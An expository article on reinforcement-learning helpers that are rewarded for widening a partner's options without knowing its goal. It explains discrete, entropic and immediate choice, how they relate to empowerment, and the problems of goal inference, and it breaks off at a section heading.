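# Agents that help others by widening their choices in multi-agent reinforcement learning

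## Helping a partner whose goal is unknown

An artificial agent trained to help a partner usually earns its reward when the partner succeeds. A small line of research in multi-agent reinforcement learning instead trains the helper without telling it the partner's goal. The helper's reward is an estimate of how many different situations the partner, another agent, can still reach.

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) describes a small grid with a door between two areas and a switch that only the helper can work. The door stays open while the helper stands on the switch. The partner starts on one side of the door, and on the other is an apple worth a reward of 1 to the partner and nothing to the helper. The helper observes where both agents stand, whether the door is open and whether the apple is still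 there, but nothing in its observations or reward marks the apple as the goal. An open door lets the partner reach more cells wherever it is heading, so a helper rewarded for that has a reason to stand on the switch.

### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning describes a world as a set of states. At each step an agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

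$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 three steps from now counts for 0.729 if $\gamma$ is 0.9, but only 0.001 if $\gamma$ is 0.1, so an agent with the lower value almost ignores rewards beyond its next move.

In the door grid both agents learned by Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$: the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each step corrects one entry a little, by a step size $\alpha$, towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$:

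$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the table settles on the right values only if the learner keeps trying every action in every state. Learners therefore mix in some random moves.

With two agents the model becomes a Markov game. The next state now depends on both actions, and each agent has its own reward function and its own discount factor. From the helper's position the partner is simply part of the world. Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained the partner beside a helper that moved at random, then froze the partner's policy and only then trained the helper, which therefore learned in a world whose rules stayed put. (When they trained both from scratch at the same time, the grids gave the same outcomes.)

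*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives the human a policy $\pi_h(a \mid s, g)$, where $g$ is one of $N$ candidate goals, and the robot a policy $\pi_r(a \mid s)$ that does not depend on $g$. One of the scores it studies still gives the robot the list of candidate goals, which the helper in the door grid does not have.

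Franzmeyer and colleagues also assume that the partner is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it takes better actions more often without always taking the best one:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^{*}(s,a)}$$

Here $Q^{*}$ is the value of the action under optimal play, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the partner favours higher-valued actions. Between two actions worth 1 and 0, a partner with $\beta = 1$ takes the better one about 73% of the time. With $\beta = 5$ it does so more than 99% of the time, and with $\beta = 0$ it picks either with equal probability. The stated justification for this assumption is that random policies are more robust and often do better when an agent sees only part of its surroundings. The assumption also serves a purpose that this justification leaves out, which takes a little information theory to explain.

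### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For an outcome $X$ with probabilities $p(x)$ it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

in bits. A partner that stands at a junction and takes each of four corridors equally often has 2 bits of entropy over where it goes next. Suppose instead that it takes one corridor 97 times in 100 and each of the others once. The entropy falls to about 0.24 bits, although all four corridors are as open as before. Entropy thus reflects the partner's habits as well as the building. In the extreme case, a partner that never varies, in a world without chance, has zero entropy everywhere, and no door that the helper opened could raise it. A helper whose reward is the entropy of the partner's future needs a partner with some randomness in it.

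Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

The last term is the entropy that remains in $Y$ once $X$ is known. Suppose a lift has two buttons, and a passenger presses either with equal probability. If the lift goes to the floor on the button, the button determines the floor and the mutual information is 1 bit. If a fault sends the lift to either floor at random, the floor still has 1 bit of entropy, but the mutual information is zero because the button has no effect on where the lift goes. The passenger sees as much variety as before but has no control over it. Franzmeyer and colleagues maximise choice, which builds on this kind of variety, whereas empowerment, an older related measure, builds on mutual information.

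### What "altruistic" means here

Franzmeyer and colleagues call their helper altruistic, starting from the common description of altruism as behaviour intended to benefit others, sometimes at a cost to the actor. Their working definition is weaker, since an agent that updates a table of numbers has no intentions in the ordinary sense. It also leaves out the cost, because the helper has no task of its own and so gives up nothing by helping. The helper's training reward is the partner's estimated choice, summed over time with discounting. The experimenters then judge the helper by the reward that the partner collects, which the helper never receives. The method succeeds to the extent that the partner's reward rises with its estimated choice, but the training does not check whether this happens.

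In two of the experiments, the helper is somewhat less cut off from information about its partner. One is a foraging game in which two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and the other is a game of tag in which helpers protect the partner from pursuers. In both, choice was computed directly from the partner's trained policy to keep estimation errors out of the results. Outside these experiments, a helper would have to estimate that policy by watching the partner. Because the policy was shaped by the partner's reward, it may also give the helper some information about the goal. In the tag game, the helpers also received a small penalty for leaving the arena.

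### Why not share the goal, or infer it?

An alternative to widening the partner's choices is to reward the helper whenever the partner succeeds, but this requires someone to specify the partner's reward. That is easy when the goal is an apple in a grid. It may be impossible when the partner is a person, because people's goals can be hard to state in full, ambiguous or even contradictory, and a misstated reward can produce behaviour that nobody wanted.

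Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to address this by inferring a reward function that would explain the partner's behaviour. It needs demonstrations by a competent agent, but the partner's expert behaviour depends on what the helper does, and the helper has yet to learn what to do. For example, a partner behind a closed door cannot demonstrate how it would fetch the apple. Franzmeyer and colleagues give this circular dependence as their reason for leaving the method out of their comparisons.

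Plentiful demonstrations would still leave the reward ambiguous. Take any function $h$ over states and replace the reward $r$ by

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} h(s')\,P(s' \mid s,a) - h(s)$$

The same policy is optimal under $r_h$ and $r$, so observing the partner cannot distinguish them. A theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that this is essentially the only ambiguity under the usual noisy-choice model, provided that the observer knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor. The ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, because the same actions are optimal under every reward in the family. But Rawat and Rust note that these rewards lead to different behaviour once the transition probabilities change, and a helper changes them when it opens a door. Observing the partner in two sufficiently different environments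 can identify the reward up to a constant, if such experiments are possible.

Inferring a goal also requires a model of how people turn goals into actions, and people are not Boltzmann-rational. They overvalue the near future, are too optimistic, and have many other documented biases. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more hopeful. They too could construct small biases with arbitrarily large effects, but only by placing the bias on exactly the actions in the data. They also proved that, under a further condition, the expected error in the reward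 grows at most linearly with the error in the model. The condition is roughly that once an action becomes less appealing as a reward parameter rises, raising the parameter further never makes it more appealing. Their tests in grids and a lunar-landing game, some with human data, were consistent with the more hopeful view.

Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque, and that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack. The second objection seems to matter more for a helper, given the ambiguity just described. The person being helped may also still be learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods that model human error assume the person's policy stays fixed.

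A helper that infers the wrong goal can stop a person from reaching the right one. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) simulated a person in the centre of a grid, boxed in by four blocks that only the helper could move. A helper that inferred the goal from two candidates brought the person to it in every trial when one candidate was correct. Success fell to 55% when neither was correct, and to 50% when the helper treated every cell as a candidate. In the failed trials, the helper put a block on the true goal and the person stopped next to it, so the helper got no further evidence from the person's movements. A helper that maximised the person's empowerment succeeded every time, though the person needed 4.8 steps on average, against 2.57 when the inferring helper had the true goal among its two candidates. When the person was in a corner instead, behind two blocks, goal inference succeeded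 in at least 90% of trials in every condition.

Reward inference works at scale where data are abundant. Rawat and Rust describe its use in Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters, fitted to demonstrations from 110 million trips, improved route quality by 16–24%. The case for doing without inference therefore depends on the setting. It is strong where demonstrations are scarce, where nobody can vouch for the list of candidate goals, or where the helper's own actions change what the partner is able to do.

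### From empowerment to choice

Researchers had a measure of an agent's options well before anyone used it to help others. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a utility function that would not need redesigning for each new task. They observed that sugar gives a bacterium more possibilities, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and that strategy in the board game Othello advanced when players discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to a player. Their measure, empowerment, is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will later sense. They used it to describe an agent's control over its own situation. In 2016 Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton applied it to computer-game companions in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*. Several earlier companions had modelled the player's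 goals explicitly, but theirs chose actions that raised the player's empowerment along with its own. In 2020 Du and colleagues applied the idea directly to assistance and tested a simplified version with human volunteers.

Empowerment takes a lot of computation, and to estimate it for another agent, a helper needs to know that agent's possible actions and have access to a simulator. The 2021 proposal, published at ICLR in 2022, replaced empowerment with choice, which a helper can in principle estimate from the states it sees the partner pass through. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies empowerment to language-model assistants, which write the predictable parts of a program and leave the design decisions to the person, again without trying to infer the goal. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander and measured how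 much the help disempowered it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved inequalities that link empowerment to a person's chances of attaining their goals, but declined to recommend any of the quantities they studied as a safe objective by itself.

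## Three measures of a partner's choice

A helper that is rewarded for widening its partner's options needs a measure of how many options the partner has at each moment. Franzmeyer and colleagues propose three. All three are based on where the partner might be $n$ steps later if it is in state $s$ at time $t$ and follows its usual policy, where $n$ is the look-ahead horizon. This future state, $S_{t+n}$, is uncertain because the policy is partly random and the world may be too. The measures differ in how they turn the spread of $S_{t+n}$ into a single number.

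### From a count to an entropy

Discrete choice is the number of states in which the partner has a positive probability of being after $n$ steps:

$$\mathrm{DC}_n(s) = \left|\{s' : P(S_{t+n}=s' \mid S_t=s) > 0\}\right|$$

The count includes only the places where the partner can be at step $n$, so it can omit places the partner could have passed through earlier. For example, if the partner must move one square at every step on a chequered floor, it is on its starting colour after any even number of steps, and the count omits every square of the other colour. If the partner can also stand still, this omission disappears once it has enough steps.

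The count is easy to interpret, but it gives a cell that the partner reaches one time in a thousand the same weight as a cell that it reaches half the time. It is also of little use in a continuous space, where the number of reachable positions is usually infinite. Entropic choice takes the probabilities into account. It is the Shannon entropy of the partner's state after $n$ steps:

$$\mathrm{EC}_n(s) = -\sum_{s'} P(S_{t+n}=s' \mid S_t=s)\,\log_2 P(S_{t+n}=s' \mid S_t=s)$$

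The two measures are connected by an inequality, $\mathrm{EC}_n(s) \le \log_2 \mathrm{DC}_n(s)$. Galvin (2014), in *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting*, derives it from Jensen's inequality: for a function that flattens out as it rises, as the logarithm does, the average of the function's values is at most the function's value at the average. Let $m$ be the number of states with positive probability $p_i$, and apply this to the quantities $1/p_i$:

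$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i} \;\le\; \log_2 \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \cdot \frac{1}{p_i} \;=\; \log_2 m$$

The two sides are equal when all $m$ states are equally likely. A partner with 3 bits of entropic choice can therefore reach at least eight states. It may be able to reach many more if it rarely goes to most of them.

### One step ahead

Even the entropy of a distribution several steps ahead can be expensive to compute. Immediate choice avoids most of the work by making two assumptions. The look-ahead horizon is a single step, and each action leads to a different state (with no chance involved in where it leads). The probability of each next state is then simply the probability of the action that leads there, so the entropy of the next state equals the entropy of the partner's policy:

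$$\mathrm{IC}(s) = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\,\log_2 \pi(a \mid s)$$

Take a partner with five actions: a step in each of four directions, and standing still. If it chooses among them uniformly, its immediate choice is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits, the maximum for five actions. Suppose instead that it takes one action with probability 0.9 and each of the other four with probability 0.025. Then

$$\mathrm{IC} = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 4 \times 0.025\log_2 0.025 \approx 0.14 + 0.53 = 0.67 \text{ bits}$$

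This entropy is 29% of the maximum, equivalent to about 1.6 equally likely actions. Most of it comes from the four actions the partner rarely takes. The one-step discrete choice is 5 for both partners.

The example also shows that a lower bound can rank situations differently from the quantity it bounds. If a helper took away three of the skewed partner's five actions, and the partner then chose evenly between the remaining two, its entropy would rise from 0.67 bits to 1 bit while its count fell from five to two. A helper that maximised entropic or immediate choice would prefer the second situation. The inequality only rules out a high entropy with a low count.

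The assumption that each action leads to a different state holds on open floor but fails next to a wall. Suppose the partner is at the end of a corridor, with walls above and below it, open floor to its left and a closed door to its right. If it tries to move into a wall or the closed door, it stays where it is. When it chooses uniformly among its five actions, it stays put with probability 0.8 and moves left with probability 0.2, so its next state has 0.72 bits of entropy. With the door open, the probabilities of staying, moving left and moving right are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy rises to 1.37 bits. The immediate choice is 2.32 bits in both cases because the partner's policy is the same.

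Immediate choice therefore reflects a change in the world only through the partner's reaction, which may move the measure in the wrong direction. If the door is open and the partner wants something behind it, the partner will walk straight through, so its actions have low entropy. If the door is closed and the partner has learned that it never opens, all its actions are equally useless, and a Boltzmann-rational partner picks among them at random, which gives maximum entropy. This case is idealised, since the partner in the grid experiments trained beside a randomly moving helper and had sometimes seen the door open. But it shows how much immediate choice depends on the assumption that actions can replace states without loss.

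### What the helper maximises

Whichever measure the helper uses, it treats the partner's choice as its own reward and maximises the expected discounted sum:

$$\pi_{\text{helper}}^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi_{\text{helper}}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, C(s_t)\right]$$

Here $C$ stands for $\mathrm{DC}_n$, $\mathrm{EC}_n$ or $\mathrm{IC}$, and $\gamma$ is the helper's discount factor. The expression has the form of an ordinary return, so the helper can learn with a standard algorithm such as Q-learning.

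The look-ahead horizon $n$ determines what counts as choice at one moment, whereas the discount factor $\gamma$ determines how the helper weighs choice at one moment against choice at another. Suppose that a helper can leave its partner with 1 bit of choice at every step, or can take two steps to clear a path, during which the partner has no choice, and give it 2 bits at every step afterwards. The discounted total is $1/(1-\gamma)$ for the first plan and $2\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$ for the second, so clearing the path is better only if $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.71. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the totals are 10 and 16.2, so the helper clears the path. At $\gamma = 0.1$ they are 1.11 and 0.02, so it leaves the path as it is.

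The horizon matters in a different way. A door five steps from the partner cannot alter a measure that looks three steps ahead. A helper with $n = 3$ gets no reward for opening that door until the partner has come closer. A far-sighted helper may still learn to open it early, since the reward arrives later and $\gamma$ carries some of its value back. It has to discover this by happening to hold the door open while the partner is near, however, and a partner that has learned to avoid a closed door might seldom be near. (A horizon that is too short can also lead the helper to block its partner, which a later section takes up.)

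Could a helper simply use a one-step measure with a discount factor close to 1, and let the sum do the looking ahead? It would be maximising something else. Hold the helper still, so that the partner's next state depends only on its current one. The chain rule for entropy, which Galvin also proves, then makes the sum of the one-step entropies, averaged over the states the partner passes through, equal to the entropy of its whole path:

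$$H(S_{t+1},\dots,S_{t+n} \mid S_t) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} H(S_{t+k} \mid S_{t+k-1})$$

Suppose a partner has only two rooms and, at each step, stays where it is or switches rooms with equal probability. Its one-step entropic choice is 1 bit, so the sum over ten steps is 10 bits. Its ten-step entropic choice is still 1 bit, because it can only end up in one of two rooms. Summing one-step measures therefore rewards a variety of routes even when they lead to the same few destinations, whereas a longer horizon rewards a variety of destinations.

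Very long horizons are also a problem, because a partner that wanders at random through connected rooms eventually has almost the same distribution of positions whichever cell it starts from. The measure can still distinguish an open building from a partly closed one, but the helper can no longer use it to judge whether the partner is better placed in this corridor or the next.

### Leaving out the helper's own movements

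With two agents in the environment, the state records both positions, so the entropy of the future state includes the helper's own movement. Suppose the partner is shut in a one-cell room while the helper steps at random to one of four neighbouring cells. After one step, the joint state has 2 bits of entropy, all from the helper's movement. A helper rewarded for this entropy could therefore score well by wandering outside the room.

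Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore condition the measure on the helper's actions over the same $n$ steps. Writing $A$ for that sequence of actions, entropic choice becomes

$$\mathrm{EC}_n(s) = H(S_{t+n} \mid A,\, S_t=s)$$

and the chain rule splits this into two terms:

$$\mathrm{EC}_n(s) = H(S_{t+n}, A \mid S_t=s) - H(A \mid S_t=s)$$

The first term is the joint entropy of the future state and the helper's actions, and the second is the entropy of the helper's actions alone. In the example both are 2 bits, so the partner's choice is correctly measured as zero. If the room had two cells and the partner was equally likely to move to either, the first term would be 3 bits and the difference would be 1 bit. The helper's random movements add the same amount to both terms, so they cancel out.

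A simpler remedy would be to delete the helper's position from the state and measure the entropy of the partner's position alone. This would deal with the pacing but would miss another case. Imagine that the partner sits in a cart and the helper pushes it to one of four rooms at random. The partner's position has 2 bits of entropy, though the partner had no part in it. Given the helper's actions the position is certain, so the conditional measure is zero. In general, conditioning removes exactly the mutual information between the helper's actions and the future state:

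$$H(S_{t+n} \mid S_t=s) - H(S_{t+n} \mid A,\, S_t=s) = I(S_{t+n}; A \mid S_t=s)$$

so a helper cannot raise its reward by making its partner's life unpredictable. Randomness from any other source, such as the faulty lift described earlier, still counts as choice.

Immediate choice needs no such correction. The partner picks its action from the current state at the same time as the helper picks its own, so the helper's action carries no information about the partner's.

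### Estimating choice by watching

For small grids, Franzmeyer and colleagues have the helper build one table of transition probabilities for each position $x$ that it can occupy itself:

$$(T_x)_{ij} = P(\text{partner is in state } j \text{ next} \mid \text{partner is in state } i,\ \text{helper is at } x)$$

The helper fills in the table by counting. The entry for $i$ and $j$ is the fraction of times that the partner, having been in $i$ while the helper was at $x$, was in $j$ one step later. To predict the partner's state $n$ steps ahead, the helper writes the current state as a row $v$, with a 1 for that state and zeros elsewhere, and multiplies it by the table $n$ times. The result, $v\,T_x^{\,n}$, is the distribution of the partner's state after those steps. The number of non-zero entries in this row is the discrete choice, and the row's entropy is the entropic choice.

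A corridor of four cells, with a door between the second and the third, is small enough to do by hand. The partner starts in the second cell. At each step it tries to go left, tries to go right or stands still, each with probability 1/3, and it stays where it is if something is in the way. These are its positions after two steps, depending on where the helper is:

| Helper's position | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Discrete choice | Entropic choice |
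|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the switch, door closed | 4/9 | 5/9 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.99 bits |
| On the switch, door open | 3/9 | 3/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 4 | 1.89 bits |

The helper doubles the count and almost doubles the entropy by standing on the switch, and it doesn't need to know what is in the third and fourth cells. If the horizon were one step and the partner were in the first cell, the two rows would be identical because the door would be out of reach.

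Multiplying by the same table $n$ times assumes that the helper stays where it is for all $n$ steps, whereas the conditional entropy of the previous section averages over everything the helper might do. With five actions and three steps there are 125 possible sequences, and the table method evaluates one of them. For a helper standing next to the switch, the method uses the closed-door table throughout and gives 0.99 bits, even though the door could be open a moment later. This matters little where the helper only has to stand in the right place, because it receives the higher figure as soon as it gets there, and the discounted sum includes that figure. It would matter more where the helper has to keep moving, for instance to walk ahead of the partner and open one door after another. No single position then keeps the partner's whole route open, so the estimate would be low in every state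 along the way.

Counting is a sound method if there is enough to count. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use the same kind of estimate for an agent's policy and for the rules of its environment, and note that it converges to the true probabilities as long as every state, and every action in it, keeps recurring. Their version requires the observer to see actions as well as states. The helper's table requires only the partner's states, which is why Yang and colleagues call choice a simpler computation than effective empowerment. (Immediate choice is an exception when it comes from an estimated policy, since the helper then has to see the partner's actions or deduce them.) The saving has a price. Each entry of the table mixes what the world permits with what the partner tends to do:

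$$(T_x)_{ij} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid i, x)\,P(j \mid i, a, x)$$

and the helper cannot pull the two apart. Once the partner changes its habits, the old counts are misleading. The partner in the experiments had a frozen policy and never changed. A person would.

The three measures also differ in how reliably a helper can estimate them from limited data. Suppose the helper has observed the earlier partner, which takes four of its five actions with probability 0.025 each, 100 times in a given state. The chance that a particular rare action has never occurred is about 8%, and the chance that at least one of the four is missing, making the helper's count too low, is about 28%. Its estimate of the entropy would be off by much less, on average about 0.03 bits too low, because rare actions contribute little to the total. So although the count is the simplest measure to state, a helper that learns by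 watching can estimate the entropy more reliably.

A grid of 100 cells needs up to 100 tables of 10,000 entries each, or a million numbers, and a grid of 1,000 cells needs up to a billion. For large or continuous environments, the proposal is to use immediate choice and estimate it with a policy-estimation network, a neural network trained to predict the partner's next action from the current state. Training raises the probability that the network gives to each action the partner took, and with enough data the best predictions are the partner's true probabilities. The entropy of the prediction is the estimate of immediate choice.

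Under this proposal, a helper that maximised the predicted entropy might steer its partner into situations because they are unfamiliar. Predicted entropy can be high because the partner has many options, but it may also be high because the network has seen too little data to predict anything and spreads its probability evenly. A passive observer does not pose this risk, since it does not influence which situations the partner enters. How serious the risk is depends on the network and on how far the helper's behaviour during training differs from its behaviour when the data were collected.

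Later work suggests that prediction from observed behaviour can at least provide a usable training signal in a very large setting. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* starts from programs that people wrote and uses a pretrained language model to judge how predictable each stretch of text was. It estimates entropy from a single sample, taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text that actually followed. For the skewed partner above, this estimate would be 0.15 bits nine times in ten and 5.32 bits one time in ten, with an average of 0.67. The method keeps the longest continuation whose estimate stays under a threshold and trains the assistant to write it. It assumes only that people would accept the text they had written themselves, and uses no reward or record of which suggestions they accepted.

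The resemblance to the helper in the grids is partial. The language model estimates how predictable programs are in general, not how undecided a particular person is. Code may be hard to predict because it is unusual, even when its author has no doubt about it. The entropy is also used to pick the training examples in advance, so the assistant does not learn from a running estimate of the person's choice.

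### What access the helper had

In the grids, the helper used the counting method. In foraging and tag, which have larger state spaces, its reward was immediate choice, read directly from the partner's trained networks. In tag, this was the median entropy over five of the partner's networks, so that one extreme value would not dominate. These two experiments therefore leave open whether a helper could have estimated this reward by watching its partner.

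They also raise a question about the phrase "without external rewards" in the title that Franzmeyer and colleagues chose, since the partner's reward shaped those networks. How much would a helper learn about the reward if it could read the whole policy? Even the whole policy leaves the reward ambiguous, and for a partner that follows a softmax rule Cao and colleagues show by how much. In a world with $N$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $Nk$ numbers. The policy supplies $N(k-1)$ independent ones, since the probabilities in each state sum to 1, and $N$ remain free. In a grid with 25 cells and five actions, the policy settles 100 of the reward's 125 dimensions. (Their result concerns a partner that takes its own future randomness into account when it values an action, which is slightly different from the Boltzmann rule that Franzmeyer and colleagues assume.)

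*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) sets out a proof by the economists Magnac and Thesmar that an observer who knows the reward of one action in every state can work out the rewards of the others. Suppose that standing still always earns nothing, as it would in a grid where only reaching an apple earns a reward. The difference between the log-probabilities of two actions equals the difference between their values, so the observer can tell from the policy how much better or worse each action is than standing still. The value of standing still is the discounted value of whatever comes next. Together these facts give one equation per state for the value of being there, and the equations have a single solution. The observer then subtracts the discounted future value from each action's value to get that action's reward. This method also requires the transition probabilities and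 the discount factor, but a helper with access to a simulator could get the transition probabilities from it.

Even without that knowledge, the policy is enough to construct a reward function that explains it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that the logarithm of the policy, $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$, is one such function. An agent trained on this reward with the same softmax rule would behave exactly like the partner in the same environment, so giving a helper the partner's policy is close to giving it a reward.

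In foraging and tag, however, the helper's reward signal was only the entropy of the policy in each state, a single number that does not depend on which action has which probability. A value of 0.67 bits indicates that the partner strongly prefers some action, but not which one. In the grid of 25 cells, this signal has 25 numbers, compared with the policy's 100. This restriction supports the description of the helper as ignorant of the goal.

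The restriction is not complete, because the entropy varies from place to place and the goal affects the pattern. Take a long corridor with a goal worth 1 on arrival, a partner with $\gamma = 0.9$ that steps either towards the goal or away from it, and $\beta = 20$ in the Boltzmann rule. At a distance of $d$ steps, the value of stepping towards the goal exceeds that of stepping away by

$$\gamma^{d-1} - \gamma^{d+1} = 0.19 \times 0.9^{\,d-1}$$

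Ten steps from the goal, the partner takes the better action 81% of the time, and its choice of action has 0.69 bits of entropy. Beside the goal, it takes the better action 98% of the time, and the entropy is 0.15 bits. The partner's entropy therefore dips around the goal. This information would hardly benefit the partner in this corridor, because a helper that maximises entropy has a reason to keep the partner away from the goal.

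In tag, the information probably helps the partner. When no pursuer is near, the partner's direction matters little, so a well-trained partner has no strong preference. When one is close, some moves lead to capture and the policy concentrates on the others. High entropy therefore means roughly that the partner is safe, which is what it is rewarded for. An untrained partner that moved at random would have the same entropy whether or not a pursuer stood beside it, so a helper rewarded for immediate choice would get no useful signal. The signal is worth maximising because the partner was trained on its own reward. On this reading, the helper in tag has no access to the partner's reward, but its own reward reflects what the partner has learned about danger.

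Reading a partner's network can also tell a helper more than it could ever learn by watching the partner act, depending on how the partner turns values into actions. Many agents trained by Q-learning are ε-greedy, meaning they take the action with the highest estimated value except for a small fixed fraction of the time, when they pick at random. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that such behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. With five actions and a random pick one time in ten, the best action has probability 0.92 and each of the others 0.02, so the policy has 0.56 bits of entropy in every state where one action is best. However long a helper watched this partner, it would find immediate choice almost constant, but if it could read the estimated values and apply a softmax to them, it would find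 that the entropy varied from state to state.

Of the three measures, discrete choice comes closest to being independent of the partner's reward. A Boltzmann-rational partner takes every action with positive probability, whatever its goal and however strongly it favours better actions, so it can reach every state that the environment permits in $n$ steps. Two partners with opposite goals therefore have the same discrete choice in every state. This holds for the exact count, but an estimate from limited observation still depends on where the partner has gone in pursuit of its goal. Entropic and immediate choice differ between partners with different goals even when computed exactly.

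To measure how much this dependence matters, one could train a second partner on a different goal, compute the entropy from its networks, and use that as the reward for a helper that assists the original partner. If the helper did as well as before, the useful part of the signal must have come from the layout of the environment. A large drop in performance would mean that the helper had relied on what the original partner had learned in training.

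## How choice differs from empowerment

Entropic choice includes randomness that the partner does not control, such as the faulty lift's. Empowerment counts only the part of the uncertainty that depends on the partner's own actions, so it measures control better but is usually harder to compute.

### Empowerment as a channel capacity

In information theory, a channel is anything that turns an input into an output with certain probabilities, such as a noisy telephone line. Its capacity is the most information that the output can carry about the input, over all ways of choosing inputs. Klyubin and colleagues applied this idea to an agent and its surroundings, with actions as the input and the later situation as the output. Let $B$ stand for the partner's next $n$ actions. The partner's empowerment in state $s$ is

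$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{\omega}\; I(S_{t+n}; B \mid S_t=s) = \max_{\omega}\,\big[H(S_{t+n} \mid S_t=s) - H(S_{t+n} \mid B,\, S_t=s)\big]$$

where $\omega$ ranges over all probability distributions on sequences of $n$ actions. As Du and colleagues point out, $\omega$ serves only to score the state and never generates any behaviour. Empowerment therefore does not depend on what the partner usually does. Effective empowerment does, because it drops the maximisation and uses the partner's own policy $\pi$:

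$$\mathcal{E}^{\pi}_n(s) = I_{\pi}(S_{t+n}; B \mid S_t=s)$$

The earlier example of the partner at the end of a corridor shows the difference. While the door is closed, four of the partner's five actions leave it where it is, and the fifth moves it left. If it chooses uniformly among them, its effective empowerment over one step is 0.72 bits, the same as the entropy of its next state. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because the two outcomes would be equally likely if it moved left half the time.

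The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is the standard way to find the maximum. It starts with equal weight on every action sequence, compares each sequence's distribution of outcomes with the average over all sequences, and shifts weight towards the sequences that differ most from that average. It repeats this until the weights settle. In the corridor, it would shift weight from the four redundant actions to the step left. The algorithm soon becomes impractical as sequences get longer, since five actions give about 244 million sequences of twelve steps.

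Effective empowerment over several steps needs care if the partner reacts to what happens. Suppose that a gust of wind carries the partner to one of four coloured squares, whatever it does, and that the partner then presses a button of the same colour, which does nothing. The partner's actions now reveal where it ended up, so the formula gives 2 bits, although neither action had any effect. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this problem with directed information, which credits actions only with what they reveal about the next state beyond what the earlier states already reveal:

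$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} I(B_{1:t}; S_t \mid S_{0:t-1})$$

This sum is zero for the partner in the wind. This version of empowerment maximises the sum over policies that can react to events, so it covers a person who watches what happens and adjusts.

### When the two measures agree

Subtracting effective empowerment from entropic choice leaves one term:

$$\mathrm{EC}_n(s) - \mathcal{E}^{\pi}_n(s) = H(S_{t+n} \mid B,\, S_t=s)$$

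Entropic choice exceeds effective empowerment by the uncertainty about the partner's future state that remains once the partner's actions are known. If the helper's moves are fixed and the transitions are deterministic, no uncertainty remains and the two measures are equal. Franzmeyer and colleagues give this as the condition under which empowerment equals entropic choice. But they have already set $\omega$, the policy that empowerment maximizes over, to the partner's policy, so the equality holds for effective empowerment.

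Empowerment proper equals something else in such a world. Each action sequence leads to one end state, so the most informative distribution picks one sequence for each reachable end state and uses them equally often. The result is the logarithm of the number of reachable end states. For a Boltzmann-rational partner, this number is its discrete choice:

$$\mathcal{E}^{\pi}_n(s) = \mathrm{EC}_n(s) \;\le\; \log_2 \mathrm{DC}_n(s) = \mathcal{E}_n(s)$$

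In a deterministic grid, a helper that counts its partner's reachable states ranks situations in the same order as one that computes empowerment, without needing any maximisation.

The correspondence depends on measuring only the end state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure information about the whole trajectory, so in deterministic settings their version of empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories. In the earlier example of the partner with two rooms, empowerment over ten steps is 1 bit if only the end state counts and 10 bits if the whole trajectory counts.

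Continuous spaces cause a further difficulty because, without noise, two end states count as different however close they are. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a fixed amount of noise to an agent's actions. Nearly identical futures then overlap, and the measure reflects how far apart futures are.

### A helper that can switch on noise

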